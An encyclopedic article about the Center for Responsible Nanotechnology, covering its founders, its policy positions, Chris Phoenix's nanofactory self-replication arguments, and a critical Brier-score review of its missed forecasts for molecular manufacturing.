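# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and Its Molecular Manufacturing Timelines

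## What the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was and what it warned about

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was a small American advocacy group that worked, mainly between 2003 and 2008, on the social and military consequences of molecular manufacturing, which nobody had yet built. Molecular manufacturing means making products by using programmed mechanical control to position atoms or molecules. Chris Phoenix, a former software engineer, and Mike Treder, who came from business, founded CRN in December 2002. They thought that a desktop machine able to build a huge range of products, including copies of itself, might exist within ten years, and that governments should start preparing immediately.

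### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and the word "nanotechnology" covers two different kinds of work at about that scale. Most of what governments and companies fund under that name is structural nanotechnology, which makes very small structures and materials with new properties, such as fine particles, coatings and electronic components. Chemists and engineers produce these in bulk, or by etching and depositing layers, without steering each molecule into place. In molecular manufacturing, a machine would position each molecule. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described it as "high-resolution manufacturing" in Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop*. The idea is to shrink a factory's machines until they can set atoms at chosen sites in a solid.

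The basic unit would be a fabricator, a nanoscale device that bonds small molecules onto a growing part. Some of these parts would be used to build another fabricator. Phoenix compared this to a blacksmith, who can forge new tools with existing ones. The comparison appears in one of the columns that the news site Nanotechnology Now collected under the heading *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology*.

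A nanofactory is a proposed machine that would hold an enormous number of fabricators, fixed in place, inside a box that could sit on a kitchen counter. The fabricators would make tiny blocks, and other machinery would join the blocks into larger and larger pieces until they formed a product of ordinary size. That product could be a second nanofactory. Years later, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix said that a factory that copies itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month (thirty doublings make 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion), provided that someone keeps supplying raw material. This is called exponential manufacturing, and much of what CRN hoped for and feared depended on it.

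CRN did not always distinguish the two meanings, and in its early statements "nanotechnology" nearly always means molecular manufacturing. Its founding press release, *Non-profit formed to advance the safe use of nanotechnology* (2003), defined nanotechnology as the building of complicated machines out of precisely designed molecules, which left out structural nanotechnology. By September 2007 Phoenix was complaining, in another of his columns, that the word had picked up several meanings and that people were applying worries about molecular manufacturing to the other fields.

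### Where the idea came from

The idea is four decades older than CRN. In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which he argued that the laws of physics do not rule out arranging atoms one by one. He also imagined small machines making still smaller ones, but he did not work out a design.

K. Eric Drexler turned the suggestion into a program. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular devices that would build a very wide range of structures, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in position. The book also described "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines run out of control and consume the living world. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical work that grew out of his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,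 Drexler moved to a design much more like an ordinary factory, with fixed machinery and successive stages of assembly. He calculated, among other things, how stiff the parts must be to keep heat from shaking them out of position. CRN's nanofactory derives from this later design. CRN came to use the word "fabricator" for what had earlier been called an assembler.

### The founders and their organization

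According to a profile on Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix took Drexler's Stanford course "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering" in 1988 and completed a master's degree in computer science there in 1991. He spent six years writing embedded software, changed careers to work on correcting dyslexia, and then went to work full time at CRN. Treder had majored in biology at the University of Washington and managed technology and communications companies, according to a speaker biography that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute printed for a conference on global catastrophic risks.

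Phoenix and Treder met by e-mail. Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003) reports that in about the spring of 2002 Phoenix sent Treder his research on how quickly molecular manufacturing might develop, and Treder replied under the subject line "Holy hell!" When the article appeared in May 2003, five months after they had founded an organization together, Phoenix was living in Arizona and Treder in New York, and they had still never met in person.

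Neither man was a laboratory scientist, which is relevant when weighing their engineering claims. Going by his own biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Phoenix's best-known technical work was the peer-reviewed paper "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory". The paper describes a machine that nobody could build at the time, and it assumes that a working fabricator already exists.

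CRN stayed tiny. In *Blogging responsibly*, Howard Lovy (2005) introduced its weblog to his readers as the work of "two guys" whose influence far outweighed their numbers. A few other people later held CRN titles, including Jessica Margolin, who was Director of Research Communities by the end of 2007. In November 2007, CRN stated on its home page, *Nanotechnology Research*, that its money came entirely from small grants and individual donations. It operated as an affiliate of World Care, an established tax-exempt charity.

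CRN was more an ally than a rival of the larger Foresight Institute, which Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett had started in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. Phoenix was a Senior Associate of Foresight, and both groups wanted the US government to pay for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Peterson asked Congress for one in April 2003. Foresight put much of its effort into getting the technology built, with prizes and conferences, while CRN concentrated on what would happen afterwards.

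Relations with the official program were cooler. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's funding program, began in 2000 and mostly funded materials science and nanoscale devices. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that leaders of the NNI and of the industry had chosen to oppose molecular manufacturing because they feared that talk of its dangers would lead policymakers to cut nanotechnology funding in general. This is only Phoenix's side, though it fits a remark by the NNI's director, Mike Roco, who told Semiconductor Digest in 2003 that public opinion could be a key roadblock to nanotechnology's success. But many scientists kept their distance simply because they did not believe in molecular manufacturing. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides called claims of early nanofactories "nonsense" in the same article and thought that the assembler might never be possible.

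### The six positions

Early in 2003 CRN published six short statements of what it believed. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, went back over them one at a time and explained what each had meant:

1. Everyone can benefit from molecular manufacturing if people use it well. Treder read this as a point about distribution: without deliberate choices, the gains might go to a few.
2. Unwise use can be very dangerous. CRN concluded that some worldwide restrictions would probably be necessary, which Treder listed among its most controversial views.
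3. People can use nanofactories safely. CRN wanted to distribute them widely, with technical limits built in on what they could make.
4. Nobody can prevent the technology, so it needs careful study.
5. Good use will require intelligent policy. The issues are too tangled for one simple solution, an unregulated market is too risky, and administrative systems must be in place before the technology is complete.
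6. The situation is urgent, because nanofactories may arrive within a decade.

These statements are somewhat in tension. If nobody can stop a determined developer, it is hard to see how worldwide restrictions would bind that developer, and CRN's answer depended heavily on the restricted factory. By 2008 Treder admitted part of the difficulty, allowing that CRN might be wrong to prefer top-down control over looser networks. He also called the aim of having policy ready before the technology "arguably unachievable", but thought it worth repeating because it made people see how disruptive the technology could be.

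The claim of urgency is more important than its place at the end of the list suggests. Treder wrote that unless CRN could establish it, the other five positions were "only of academic interest", at least for a long time. He was right, because all five could be true of a machine that arrives in 2150, and such a distant machine would not require an organization in 2003. CRN's whole appeal to governments therefore depended on its forecast dates, which it had already pushed back by about five years when Treder wrote his review. Phoenix gave another reason for haste in July 2003, when CRN answered a Greenpeace report on new technologies. He told Nanotechnology Now that once engineers started work in earnest, the field "could take off very quickly".

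### The dangers, and the case against a ban

CRN worried mainly about what people would do with nanofactories. Its first outline of dangers, from the spring of 2003, included economic disruption, terrorism, black markets and unstable arms races. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) drew on similar fears to define responsible nanotechnology as forestalling a new arms race, keeping any one nation, bloc or corporation from monopolizing the technology, sharing its benefits widely, regulating its effects on the environment, and guarding against economic and social collapse. CRN also warned on its home page that unwise or malicious use of the technology could threaten the survival of the human race.

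Grey goo, the danger the public knew best, ranked low. Phoenix told GiveWell that a machine living off the landscape would need a mobile miniature factory, an equally mobile processor for its raw material, its own small computer and a way to harvest that material, all in a package too small to clean up easily. This would take a lot of difficult engineering and have no practical use, though he still thought somebody would eventually try. The foundation now named Coefficient Giving reached a compatible view in its review *atomically precise manufacturing*, judging that such machines would have to be designed deliberately and that it was highly uncertain whether they were possible. Phoenix worried far more about weapons. For example, a country with nanofactories could produce exponentially growing numbers of mosquito-like devices that deliver a deadly substance.

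Despite its warnings, CRN opposed stopping the research from its first weeks. In early 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organization critical of new technologies, called for a moratorium. CRN replied in a release on Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would make nobody safer, since it would drive research underground and could create an unstable black market. Treder added that more research was the quickest way to bring the benefits to poor people. Two weeks later, in a second release, CRN described giving the technology up completely as no less dangerous than developing it without limits. Both statements rested on an assumption that Treder stated that April, also on Nanotechnology Now: "Sooner or later, someone will develop MNT" (molecular nanotechnology, another name for molecular manufacturing). Anyone who accepts that premise will see a ban as a way of choosing who develops the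 technology first. Whitesides did not accept it, so he saw no technology to ban.

### Activities to 2008

CRN's output was mostly writing and talking. Treder once toured twelve cities in Australia and New Zealand in three weeks, and told ScienceBlog, in *Nanotechnology’s Radical Future*, that he had drawn big audiences everywhere. The main dated events are these:

- January 2003: CRN announced its founding, and soon afterwards published its six positions.
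- October 2003: it released a conference paper on three systems of ethics, and argued on Nanotechnology Now that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks.
- January 2004: Phoenix and Treder began a daily weblog.
- February 2005: CRN presented a paper, by request, to a committee that the US National Academy of Sciences had organized to prepare a study for Congress. The published version is Phoenix (2005), *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*. In the accompanying release, Treder (2005), *Molecular Manufacturing*, CRN presented the work as a series of steps from existing tools.
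- August 2005: it named the first members of a policy task force, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as reported in ScienceBlog's *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano’s Societal Implications*.
- 2007: it assembled eight scenarios of the near future. In October Phoenix live-blogged the conference that launched a technical roadmap for the field, as the blog Somewhereville recalled in *Productive Nanosystems* (2007).
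- February 2008: Treder published the five-year review.

### What became of it

There is little record of the Center after 2008. Treder's column of 21 November 2008 is the last in Nanotechnology Now's list. At about that time he became full-time managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to the transhumanist movement. Hughes (2011) writes in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* that he persuaded Treder to join, and that Treder stepped down after three years to become a fellow there. The Center had only two people, so losing one must have been a severe setback, and it probably explains much of the gap in the record.

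A biography from the Institute for the Future, a California forecasting group, still listed the futurist Jamais Cascio as CRN's Director of Impacts Analysis; it seems to date from about 2010. The circle around CRN was also shrinking. IEEE Spectrum noted in *The Shrinking Nanotechnology Blog Universe* that nanotechnology blogs had closed one after another, including Lovy's, and connected his farewell with the field's turn from Drexler's ideas towards materials science.

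Phoenix kept his title, Director of Research, longest. In October 2008 he was a guest on the interview program The Future and You (2008), where he discussed, among other topics, why molecular manufacturing might prove impossible to regulate, although CRN wanted worldwide controls. He still had the title when he spoke to GiveWell in August 2014. In 2003 CRN had called for a single international program to develop the technology, but by 2014 Phoenix had come to think that a loose public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project, because progress would be slower and no country would be likely to gain a decisive lead. CRN's website was still online in June 2020, when the Internet Archive copied it. CRN seems never to have publicly announced that it was closing, and the date it stopped work is uncertain.

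## Why the Center thought a factory could copy itself

CRN's claim that the technology could take off quickly rested on an engineering argument, which its research director made in two papers. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, drew up a tabletop factory on the assumption that somebody already had a working fabricator. In the paper he prepared for the National Academy's committee in 2005, Phoenix turned to the earlier part of the road and asked how engineers might get from existing laboratory tools to such a machine. He marked out three milestones:

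1. **Basic molecular manufacturing.** A machine under digital control assembles molecules precisely. It might make sensors, research tools and small amounts of some drugs.
2. **Exponential molecular manufacturing.** Such machines can build more working machines of the same kind, so output can grow to useful quantities.
3. **Integrated molecular manufacturing.** The machines combine their tiny outputs into large products.

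Phoenix thought laboratories had almost reached the first milestone and that preliminary design work on the second could start immediately. He relied on his own 2003 factory design for the third.

### What laboratories had done by 2005

The claim about the first milestone drew on several separate experiments. In 2004 Liao and Seeman reported a DNA device that joins short DNA strands in an order the experimenter sets by adding other strands. Aono had carried single silicon atoms from place to place in a crystal and automated the process well enough to make flat patterns. Hersam had removed selected single hydrogen atoms from silicon at room temperature. Oyabu's group came closest to what CRN had in mind, because they pulled out single silicon atoms and put them back using mechanical force alone, though they had not yet reported a pattern of several atoms.

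Experimenters could therefore make a reaction happen at a molecule or site they chose. Nobody had built a working machine part this way, let alone a tool that made another tool. Phoenix based everything he wrote about the second and third milestones on calculation.

### Why a smaller tool produces more

Most of the atom-moving experiments used scanning probe microscopes, instruments that examine a surface with an extremely sharp tip and can also push or pull atoms with it. They are hopeless as factories because each is enormous compared with what it places. Phoenix measured this with a quantity he called relative productivity, the speed at which a tool can turn out its own mass of product:

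relative productivity = (mass placed per operation × operations per second) ÷ mass of the tool

Suppose an engineer makes the tool ten times smaller in every direction. Its volume, and so its mass, falls by a factor of 1,000. It also works about ten times faster, since each movement covers a tenth of the distance. If it still places one atom at a time, its output per unit of mass rises by a factor of 1,000 × 10, or 10,000. In general, output per unit of mass is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the tool's length.

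Phoenix's worked example starts with a microscope that weighs 2 kg, measures about 10 cm and places ten carbon atoms a second. A carbon atom has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so the microscope deposits 2 × 10⁻²⁵ kg a second. To deposit its own mass it needs 2 ÷ (2 × 10⁻²⁵) = 10²⁵ seconds, or roughly 300 million billion years. Phoenix gave 10²⁶ seconds, which is ten times too long. (He then converted this to six billion billion years, when it is about three billion billion.)

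He next shrank the tool by a factor of a million, from 10 cm to 100 nanometres. Under the fourth-power rule, this makes it 10²⁴ times more productive for its mass, so his figure falls to 100 seconds and the corrected one to 10. A direct count confirms the correction. The shrunken tool has the mass of 100 million carbon atoms, and placing that many at ten million a second takes ten seconds.

The slip does not undermine the argument, because the rule compares a large tool with a small one and so holds whatever the starting figure. The error made Phoenix's case look weaker than his own inputs allowed. He also thought a tool that took 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, would still be very worthwhile, and noted that an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink. The assumed speed is a much larger uncertainty, since ten million operations a second is about ten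 times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. But a tool a thousand times slower would still keep up with the printer. The rule assumes, but cannot establish, that a controllable tool 100 nanometres wide can exist and place atoms reliably.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Phoenix calculated that a fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of anything, so even a very fast one is useless alone. The solution is exponential manufacturing, in which each factory copies itself daily, so that one becomes about a thousand in ten days, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.

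This growth would run into limits well before the end of the month. By Phoenix's energy estimates, a one-gigawatt power station could support the production of about 12,000 factories a day, each weighing 8 kg. The thirtieth doubling alone would add more than 500 million factories and require nearly 45,000 such stations, several times the capacity of all the power plants in the world. Phoenix knew that thousands of nanofactories would need new sources of power and proposed solar collectors. In the 2003 paper, he made a more modest forecast than the doubling arithmetic implies, writing that there could be enough factories for the world's population in a few months if the raw material proved easy to make.

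### Three routes to a tool that copies itself

Phoenix did not commit himself to one kind of chemistry in 2005. He compared three broad routes to the second milestone.

| Route | How the machine would build | Main attraction | What was missing in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer | It links small units into a chain, and the chain folds into a working shape | Living cells already do this, and DNA folds predictably | A machine that could make all its own parts |
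| Solid built in solution | It sets small molecular blocks directly into a solid, in liquid | No extreme conditions, and no need to rely on folding | Nearly everything: few people had studied it, and nobody had explored moving parts |
| Solid built in vacuum | It holds every reactive molecule mechanically and adds one or a few atoms at a time | Very strong, stiff products such as diamond, with little friction | A complete, tested set of reactions, and a way to keep the tool tips clean |

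The polymer route seemed closest to working. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is itself a folded chain that builds other chains to order, so the principle was already proven. The engineering demands are also mild. The machine works in one place and only has to control whether the next unit is added, so it does not need a rigid arm. Phoenix suggested that a variant of the Liao and Seeman device could build a copy of itself if it could pick single units or consisted of a few short repeated sequences. He called the remaining distance "a fairly small step".

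The vacuum route could lead to far better products. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed in the long term to build a diamond-based factory, argued that machines made from DNA or other biological materials could never produce anything close to diamond in strength, stiffness or range of working temperatures. Phoenix's 2003 factory design also depends on diamond, and he set biological fabricators aside in that paper partly because they did not seem able to make diamond.

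The argument has a gap because the most encouraging evidence for a self-copying tool came from polymers, while the calculations about a fast and powerful factory assumed diamond built in vacuum, for which chemists had the least complete set of reactions. A DNA machine that copied itself would have reached the second milestone without bringing the 2003 factory much closer. Phoenix saw the routes as a continuum and thought that tools made in solution might help build the first vacuum tools. Another CRN study, funded by NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, developed this idea further. According to the Foresight Institute's *moving closer to real molecular manufacturing*, the study described two ways to make the initial tools with existing technology and a series of small improvements that would lead from those tools to a nanofactory.

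### How tiny blocks become a large product

The 2003 paper is mainly about the third milestone. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one cube per cycle, 200 nanometres wide and containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Simple cranes push eight cubes together to form a cube twice as wide, and larger cranes then push eight of those together. After nineteen rounds, the cube is 200 nm × 2¹⁹ wide, or about 10.5 cm. It contains 8¹⁹ of the original cubes, roughly 144 quadrillion, so the factory needs at least that many fabricators.

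Rows of small ridges on the blocks' faces hold them together without glue or bolts. When two faces meet, the ridges interlock and spread sideways until a thin wedge slips into the gap and locks them. Phoenix estimated that such a joint would have about half to two-thirds of the strength of solid diamond, depending on the ridges' size. Products could leave the factory folded and open out afterwards, so they could be larger than the factory itself. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle included the design in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, where they noted that it wastes some space to keep the layout simple.

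With so many small parts, some are bound to fail, if only because background radiation breaks them. Phoenix proposed installing nine units wherever the factory needed eight. If each unit has a small probability q of failing, the group fails only when two or more of the nine do, which has a probability of about 36q². He put the yearly failure rate of a fabricator at 0.00024. One spare in nine cuts the group's yearly rate to about two in a million, and a second layer of the same arrangement cuts it to less than one in a billion. Four such layers at the bottom of the factory would be ample and would require about 60% more fabricators.

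On these assumptions, Phoenix designed a machine about a metre wide and deep and half a metre high, weighing 10 kg or less. It would make 4 kg of product every three hours and draw about 200 kilowatts, far more than a household supply could provide. He thought a home version could run more slowly. His overview gives fifteen hours as the minimum time for the machine to build a duplicate, but a later calculation in the same paper gives three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours.

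The three-hour cycle is the least well-supported number in the design. Merkle had calculated that his proposed assembler would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms, because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid. Phoenix replaced the pulses with a computer inside the factory and assumed a tenfold gain in speed. He described the result as "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had a detailed fabricator design. At Merkle's original speed, Phoenix's factory would need three to five days to copy itself. Growth would still be exponential and very fast by industrial standards.

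A more serious difficulty is that each fabricator would have to place over a billion atoms in three hours with almost no errors. At the time, the best mechanical experiment had moved silicon atoms one by one. In a statement in KurzweilAI's *Personal nanofactory design raises prepardness concerns* (2003), Phoenix claimed that everything in the factory was within reach of current engineering except the fabricator mechanism, which he conceded would take significant research. Lewis (2009) accepted the case for a quick advance from fabricator to factory but noted that the proposal does not address how to build the first fabricator.

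### From the first fabricator to a factory in months

Ted Kaehler had argued in 1996 that molecular manufacturing would not bring a sudden jump in capability, because engineers would have to test each new product and technique. Phoenix wrote the 2003 paper partly to dispute this. He counted the steps needed to grow a full factory from one fabricator. Twelve doublings, at two cycles each, would give 4,096 fabricators. These would build the first production module, a unit a few thousandths of a millimetre across with its own computer, in three cycles. Another 44 doublings, at five or more cycles each, would produce about 18 trillion modules, which together make a tabletop factory. Phoenix put the total at 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days at three hours a cycle, "if every design works correctly the first time".

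Phoenix expected some delays but thought they would be short. The factory repeats a few simple designs at many sizes, so most steps would need little new engineering. Its parts are mechanical, and engineers could design and simulate them while chemists were still working on the fabricator. A failed machine would take hours to rebuild, which would make the work more like debugging software than building ordinary machinery. When Rocky Rawstern (2003) asked in *All About Bootstrapping* how long a crash program would need, Phoenix allowed several years for the fabricator and "another three months or so" for the factory. That leaves about fifty days for delays, but a week's delay at each of the sixty or so steps would add more than a year.

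The blogger selenite0, whom Phoenix addressed as Karl, made objections of this kind in September 2004. He thought the basic design could work but disputed the speed of copying. He pointed out that a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooling plant, so the time needed to copy those counts as well. Phoenix had already admitted that he had not calculated the mass of the cooling plant. Copying the extra equipment would slow the doubling but not stop it, provided that the factory can make that equipment. If each factory needed, say, 100 kg of it, production at 4 kg every three hours would take about three days, and thirty doublings would take more than three months instead of one.

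The two men also disagreed about how much engineers could settle before the first fabricator existed. Phoenix argued that good simulations would put limits on the uncertainties, and that engineers could overdesign the parts to allow for them. selenite0 replied that simulations cannot reveal "unknown unknowns", which he regarded as the biggest problem in any new technology. He expected the first self-copying system to be slow and uncompetitive, and thought that a useful one would take time to develop. selenite0's argument was stronger, since nobody had any experience of building such machines from which to estimate the limits. But Phoenix had also written that even a year would be too short to make policy, and that point did not depend on the 40 days.

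He later treated the step from the first tools to a factory as less automatic. According to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of an interview with him, he thought a well-planned public project of hobbyists and academics had a reasonable chance of achieving molecular manufacturing without exponential growth, at the scale of a cubic micron, within five years. He did not expect such a project to produce a nanofactory soon afterwards.

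## The Center's forecast dates and how they changed

CRN's forecast dates depended mainly on when somebody would build the first fabricator, because Phoenix expected a factory to follow within months. The founders gave dates many times between 2002 and 2014, in short articles, press releases and an interview, and did not always agree with each other. Phoenix made the earliest forecast in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* (2002), five months before he and Treder founded CRN. He made another in "Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning" (2003), in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report*. Treder gave his own dates in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist* (2004), *A Time to Prepare* (2005) and *Predicting the Future* (2006). More dates appeared with the eight scenarios of December 2007, in the introduction to CRN's *Nanotechnology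 Tomorrows* and in a press release, ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*.

| Stated | By | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Phoenix | Possibly in under ten years (2012), likely in fifteen (2017), almost certainly within thirty (2032) | "Likely" date missed, last date still open |
| Early 2003 | CRN's six positions | Possibly within a decade (2013) | No nanofactory by then, but CRN had claimed only a possibility |
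| Summer 2003 | Phoenix | Possibly in ten years (2013), "very little doubt" within three decades (2033) | Last date still open |
| March 2004 | Treder | Almost certainly within twenty years (2024), perhaps much sooner | Missed |
| January 2005 | Treder | Might exist by 2010, likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | "Likely" and "almost certainly" dates missed |
| September 2006 | Treder on tour, in ScienceBlog | Could exist within fifteen years (2021) | No nanofactory by then, but again only a possibility |
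| November 2006 | Treder | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | Both missed |
| December 2007 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | No later than 2022, as an assumption for scenario writers | Did not come true |
| February 2008 | Treder | Might exist by 2010–2015, more plausibly by 2015–2020, almost certainly by 2020–2025 | Last two missed |
| August 2014 | Phoenix, to GiveWell | A secret government program might take as few as ten years from its start | No calendar date to check |

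In 2008 Treder described the 2010, 2015 and 2020 dates as CRN's original claim, so they may be older than the January 2005 article. The year by which the founders felt almost certain of molecular manufacturing changed from 2032 and 2033 to 2024, then 2020, and finally 2025. Phoenix gave the two thirty-year limits and Treder gave the shorter ones, so part of the change may be a difference between the two men. But Treder presented 2015 and 2020 as CRN's projections, and neither man explained in these articles how the limit went from thirty years to fifteen.

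### What the dates rested on

Phoenix explained his reasoning most fully in 2002. He warned that nobody could give a sensible timeline, because many of the likely causes of delay had nothing to do with technology. The arrival date depended on when a serious project started and how long it took, and he thought politics would largely decide the start date.

To estimate how long a government in a hurry would need, he started from a simple assembler design by Merkle and divided the remaining work into four steps: improve the design, solve each sub-problem, combine and test the best solutions, and use the crude first machine to build a better one. He thought this might take five to eight years with a few billion dollars and perhaps 10,000 researchers trying many solutions at once.

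Phoenix's estimate for a private company was much looser. He supposed that no company would start until it could be fairly sure of succeeding in under three years for $100 million. He guessed that the necessary technologies would take ten years to mature, a number he admitted came "out of the air", and that making a convincing business case would take five more. With up to three years for the project itself, the total comes to about 2020. That is about the year Treder later called almost certain, and it includes no margin for delays. Phoenix summarized his own forecast as "likely in fifteen" years, or 2017. That leaves no time for the company's project, so the date depends on a government moving first.

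A year later, in 2003, Phoenix used the same $100 million figure in a forecast. He wrote that a successful program might need billions of dollars and several years if it started immediately, but that one started a decade later might need only $100 million, which many corporations and nations could afford. He expected the cost to fall because enabling technologies were improving every year. Chemists were finding new families of structural molecules, laboratories were gaining new ways to make and see things at the nanoscale, and faster computers would help chemists simulate chemical reactions.

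If the cost falls from $1 billion to $100 million in ten years, it halves about every three years. If the program cost $5 billion at the start, the cost would have to halve in less than two years. Computing has become cheaper at about that rate, but Phoenix offered no figures to show that a large research program ever had. Better tools lower the cost of each experiment, but the program's cost also depends on how many experiments it needs, which nobody knew because nobody had built such a machine.

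The same assumption may explain the thirty-year limit. If the cost falls tenfold each decade, a $1 billion program would cost about $1 million after thirty years. Phoenix wrote in 2002 that by then an assembler "might make a good PhD thesis".

Phoenix's estimate of how long a crash program would take did not fall between 2002 and 2014, though he believed the tools were improving. In 2002 he estimated five to eight years, and expected a program begun three years later to have a rather easier task. In 2014 he told GiveWell that a secret government program might take as few as ten years. Both figures are rough lower limits, so the increase may mean little. He also put current spending on the field at about $1 million a year, assuming that no secret project existed, which is roughly a thirtieth of the yearly spending he imagined for a commercial project.

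Another of his forecasts had a much earlier date. He expected somebody to build a bacterium from scratch within four years of the synthetic poliovirus announced in July 2002. In 2010, almost eight years after the virus, Craig Venter's group reported a bacterial cell running on a synthesized genome, but they had put that genome into an existing cell.

None of this is an explicit model. A forecaster with a model would have estimated the chance that the chemistry works, the chance that somebody pays for a program in a given year, and the time the program then needs, and combined them into a probability for each date. Treder wrote in November 2006 that CRN had "solid grounds" for its estimate, but did not say what they were. After his tour that September, he said in a release on ScienceBlog that no one knew for sure how soon the changes would come, but that "our analysis" pointed to an earlier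 date than most people realized.

In January 2005 Treder attached a condition to the dates: "assuming the theory works". A reader who accepts a 95% chance of a nanofactory by 2020 if the theory is right, but gives the theory only an even chance, would get an overall probability of 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, far short of "almost certainly". Treder left the condition out when he repeated the dates in November 2006 and again in 2008. The route to a nanofactory was also unsettled, and Phoenix was still comparing three options two months after the January article.

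The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan was easier to check than CRN's dates. It appears on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The Collaboration budgeted about $5 million over five years for a first stage, and its researchers hoped to be able to place carbon at chosen positions on a diamond surface by the end of it. An outsider could therefore see after five years whether the work was on schedule. The Collaboration also warned that without proper focus the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times more. CRN gave no such checkpoint, so outsiders had little evidence for judging its dates until the deadlines arrived.

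According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler gave two estimates in 1994 that he called conservative: ten years for someone worried that a competitor would develop the technology first, and twenty for someone counting on its benefits. These are dates for planning. A cautious defence ministry might prepare for the earlier one while thinking it improbable. CRN's "might become a reality by 2010" can be read more charitably as a planning date too, but its "almost certainly" by 2020 is a claim about what will happen.

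### The revision of 2008

When Treder reviewed CRN's first five years, he believed that CRN and its allies had apparently won the argument over whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. He thought the larger question was how soon it would arrive, because he saw "a huge difference" between a technology that will arrive someday and one that will arrive soon. He reported that CRN had recently moved its dates back by about five years. He had still been giving the old dates in November 2006, so the change came within the next fifteen months.

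In January 2003, the three original dates were about seven, twelve and seventeen years away. In February 2008, the later ends of the new ranges (2015, 2020 and 2025) were also about that far away. By that measure, which fits Treder's own description of the shift, the expected wait had not shortened in five years. But each new range begins at the old date, and measured to the middle of each range, the wait had shortened by about two and a half years.

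Treder gave no good reason for moving the dates. He pointed to "remarkable progress" in the enabling technologies since CRN's founding, but if that progress had been as fast as CRN originally expected, the dates should not have changed.

Two months earlier, Treder had sounded less confident. CRN had asked the scenario writers to assume that nanofactories would arrive no later than 2022, and he told ScienceBlog that a fifteen-year time frame was "arguably optimistic", though "by no means outrageous". (One of the eight stories, in CRN's *Nano Tomorrows*, is titled "A Goal Postponed".) Calling 2022 optimistic is hard to reconcile with CRN's view that 2015 to 2020 was more plausible and that nanofactories would almost certainly arrive by 2025, unless "almost certainly" meant much less than it usually does.

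The same press release listed four recent events that, in CRN's view, increased the potential for rapid development. The US National Research Council had called for experimental research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had invited proposals for building with sharp tips at close to atomic precision. The British government had announced grants for nanomachines that would assemble materials molecule by molecule, and a group of specialists had published a technical roadmap. These events showed that some official bodies had begun to take an interest, but they were reviews, plans and offers of money, and none was a laboratory result that brought a self-copying tool closer.

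### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody had built a nanofactory by October 2026. This does not refute CRN's claims that one "might" exist by 2010 or 2013, since "might" allows for either outcome. The forecast that one was "likely" by 2015 counts against CRN, though likely events fairly often fail to happen. The "almost certainly" forecasts for 2020, 2024 and 2025 failed as clearly as probabilistic forecasts can.

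The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events, shows how much the confidence worsened the forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is completely certain and wrong scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

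CRN never put percentages on its phrases, so the ones below are only an illustrative reading of them.

| Original claim | Assumed probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might exist by 2010 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Likely by 2015 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| Almost certainly by 2020 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| Mean | | | 0.455 |

The mean score of 0.455 is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the last claim accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Lower percentages of 10%, 55% and 90% still give a mean of 0.374. If the first two phrases stay at 20% and 65%, "almost certainly" would have to mean about 54% to bring the mean down to 0.25. The revised dates from 2008 also score 0.455 if the same percentages apply to the later end of each range.

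The three outcomes are not independent, because if nobody had built a nanofactory by 2020, nobody had built one by 2010 or 2015 either. The score therefore measures one mistake at three dates. It fairly describes how wrong this forecast was, but one forecast is much too small a sample to show how good CRN's founders were at forecasting in general.

Phoenix's later dates score better. With the same percentages, the two parts of his 2002 forecast whose dates have passed average 0.231, slightly better than answering 50% every time, because he used "almost certainly" only for 2032.

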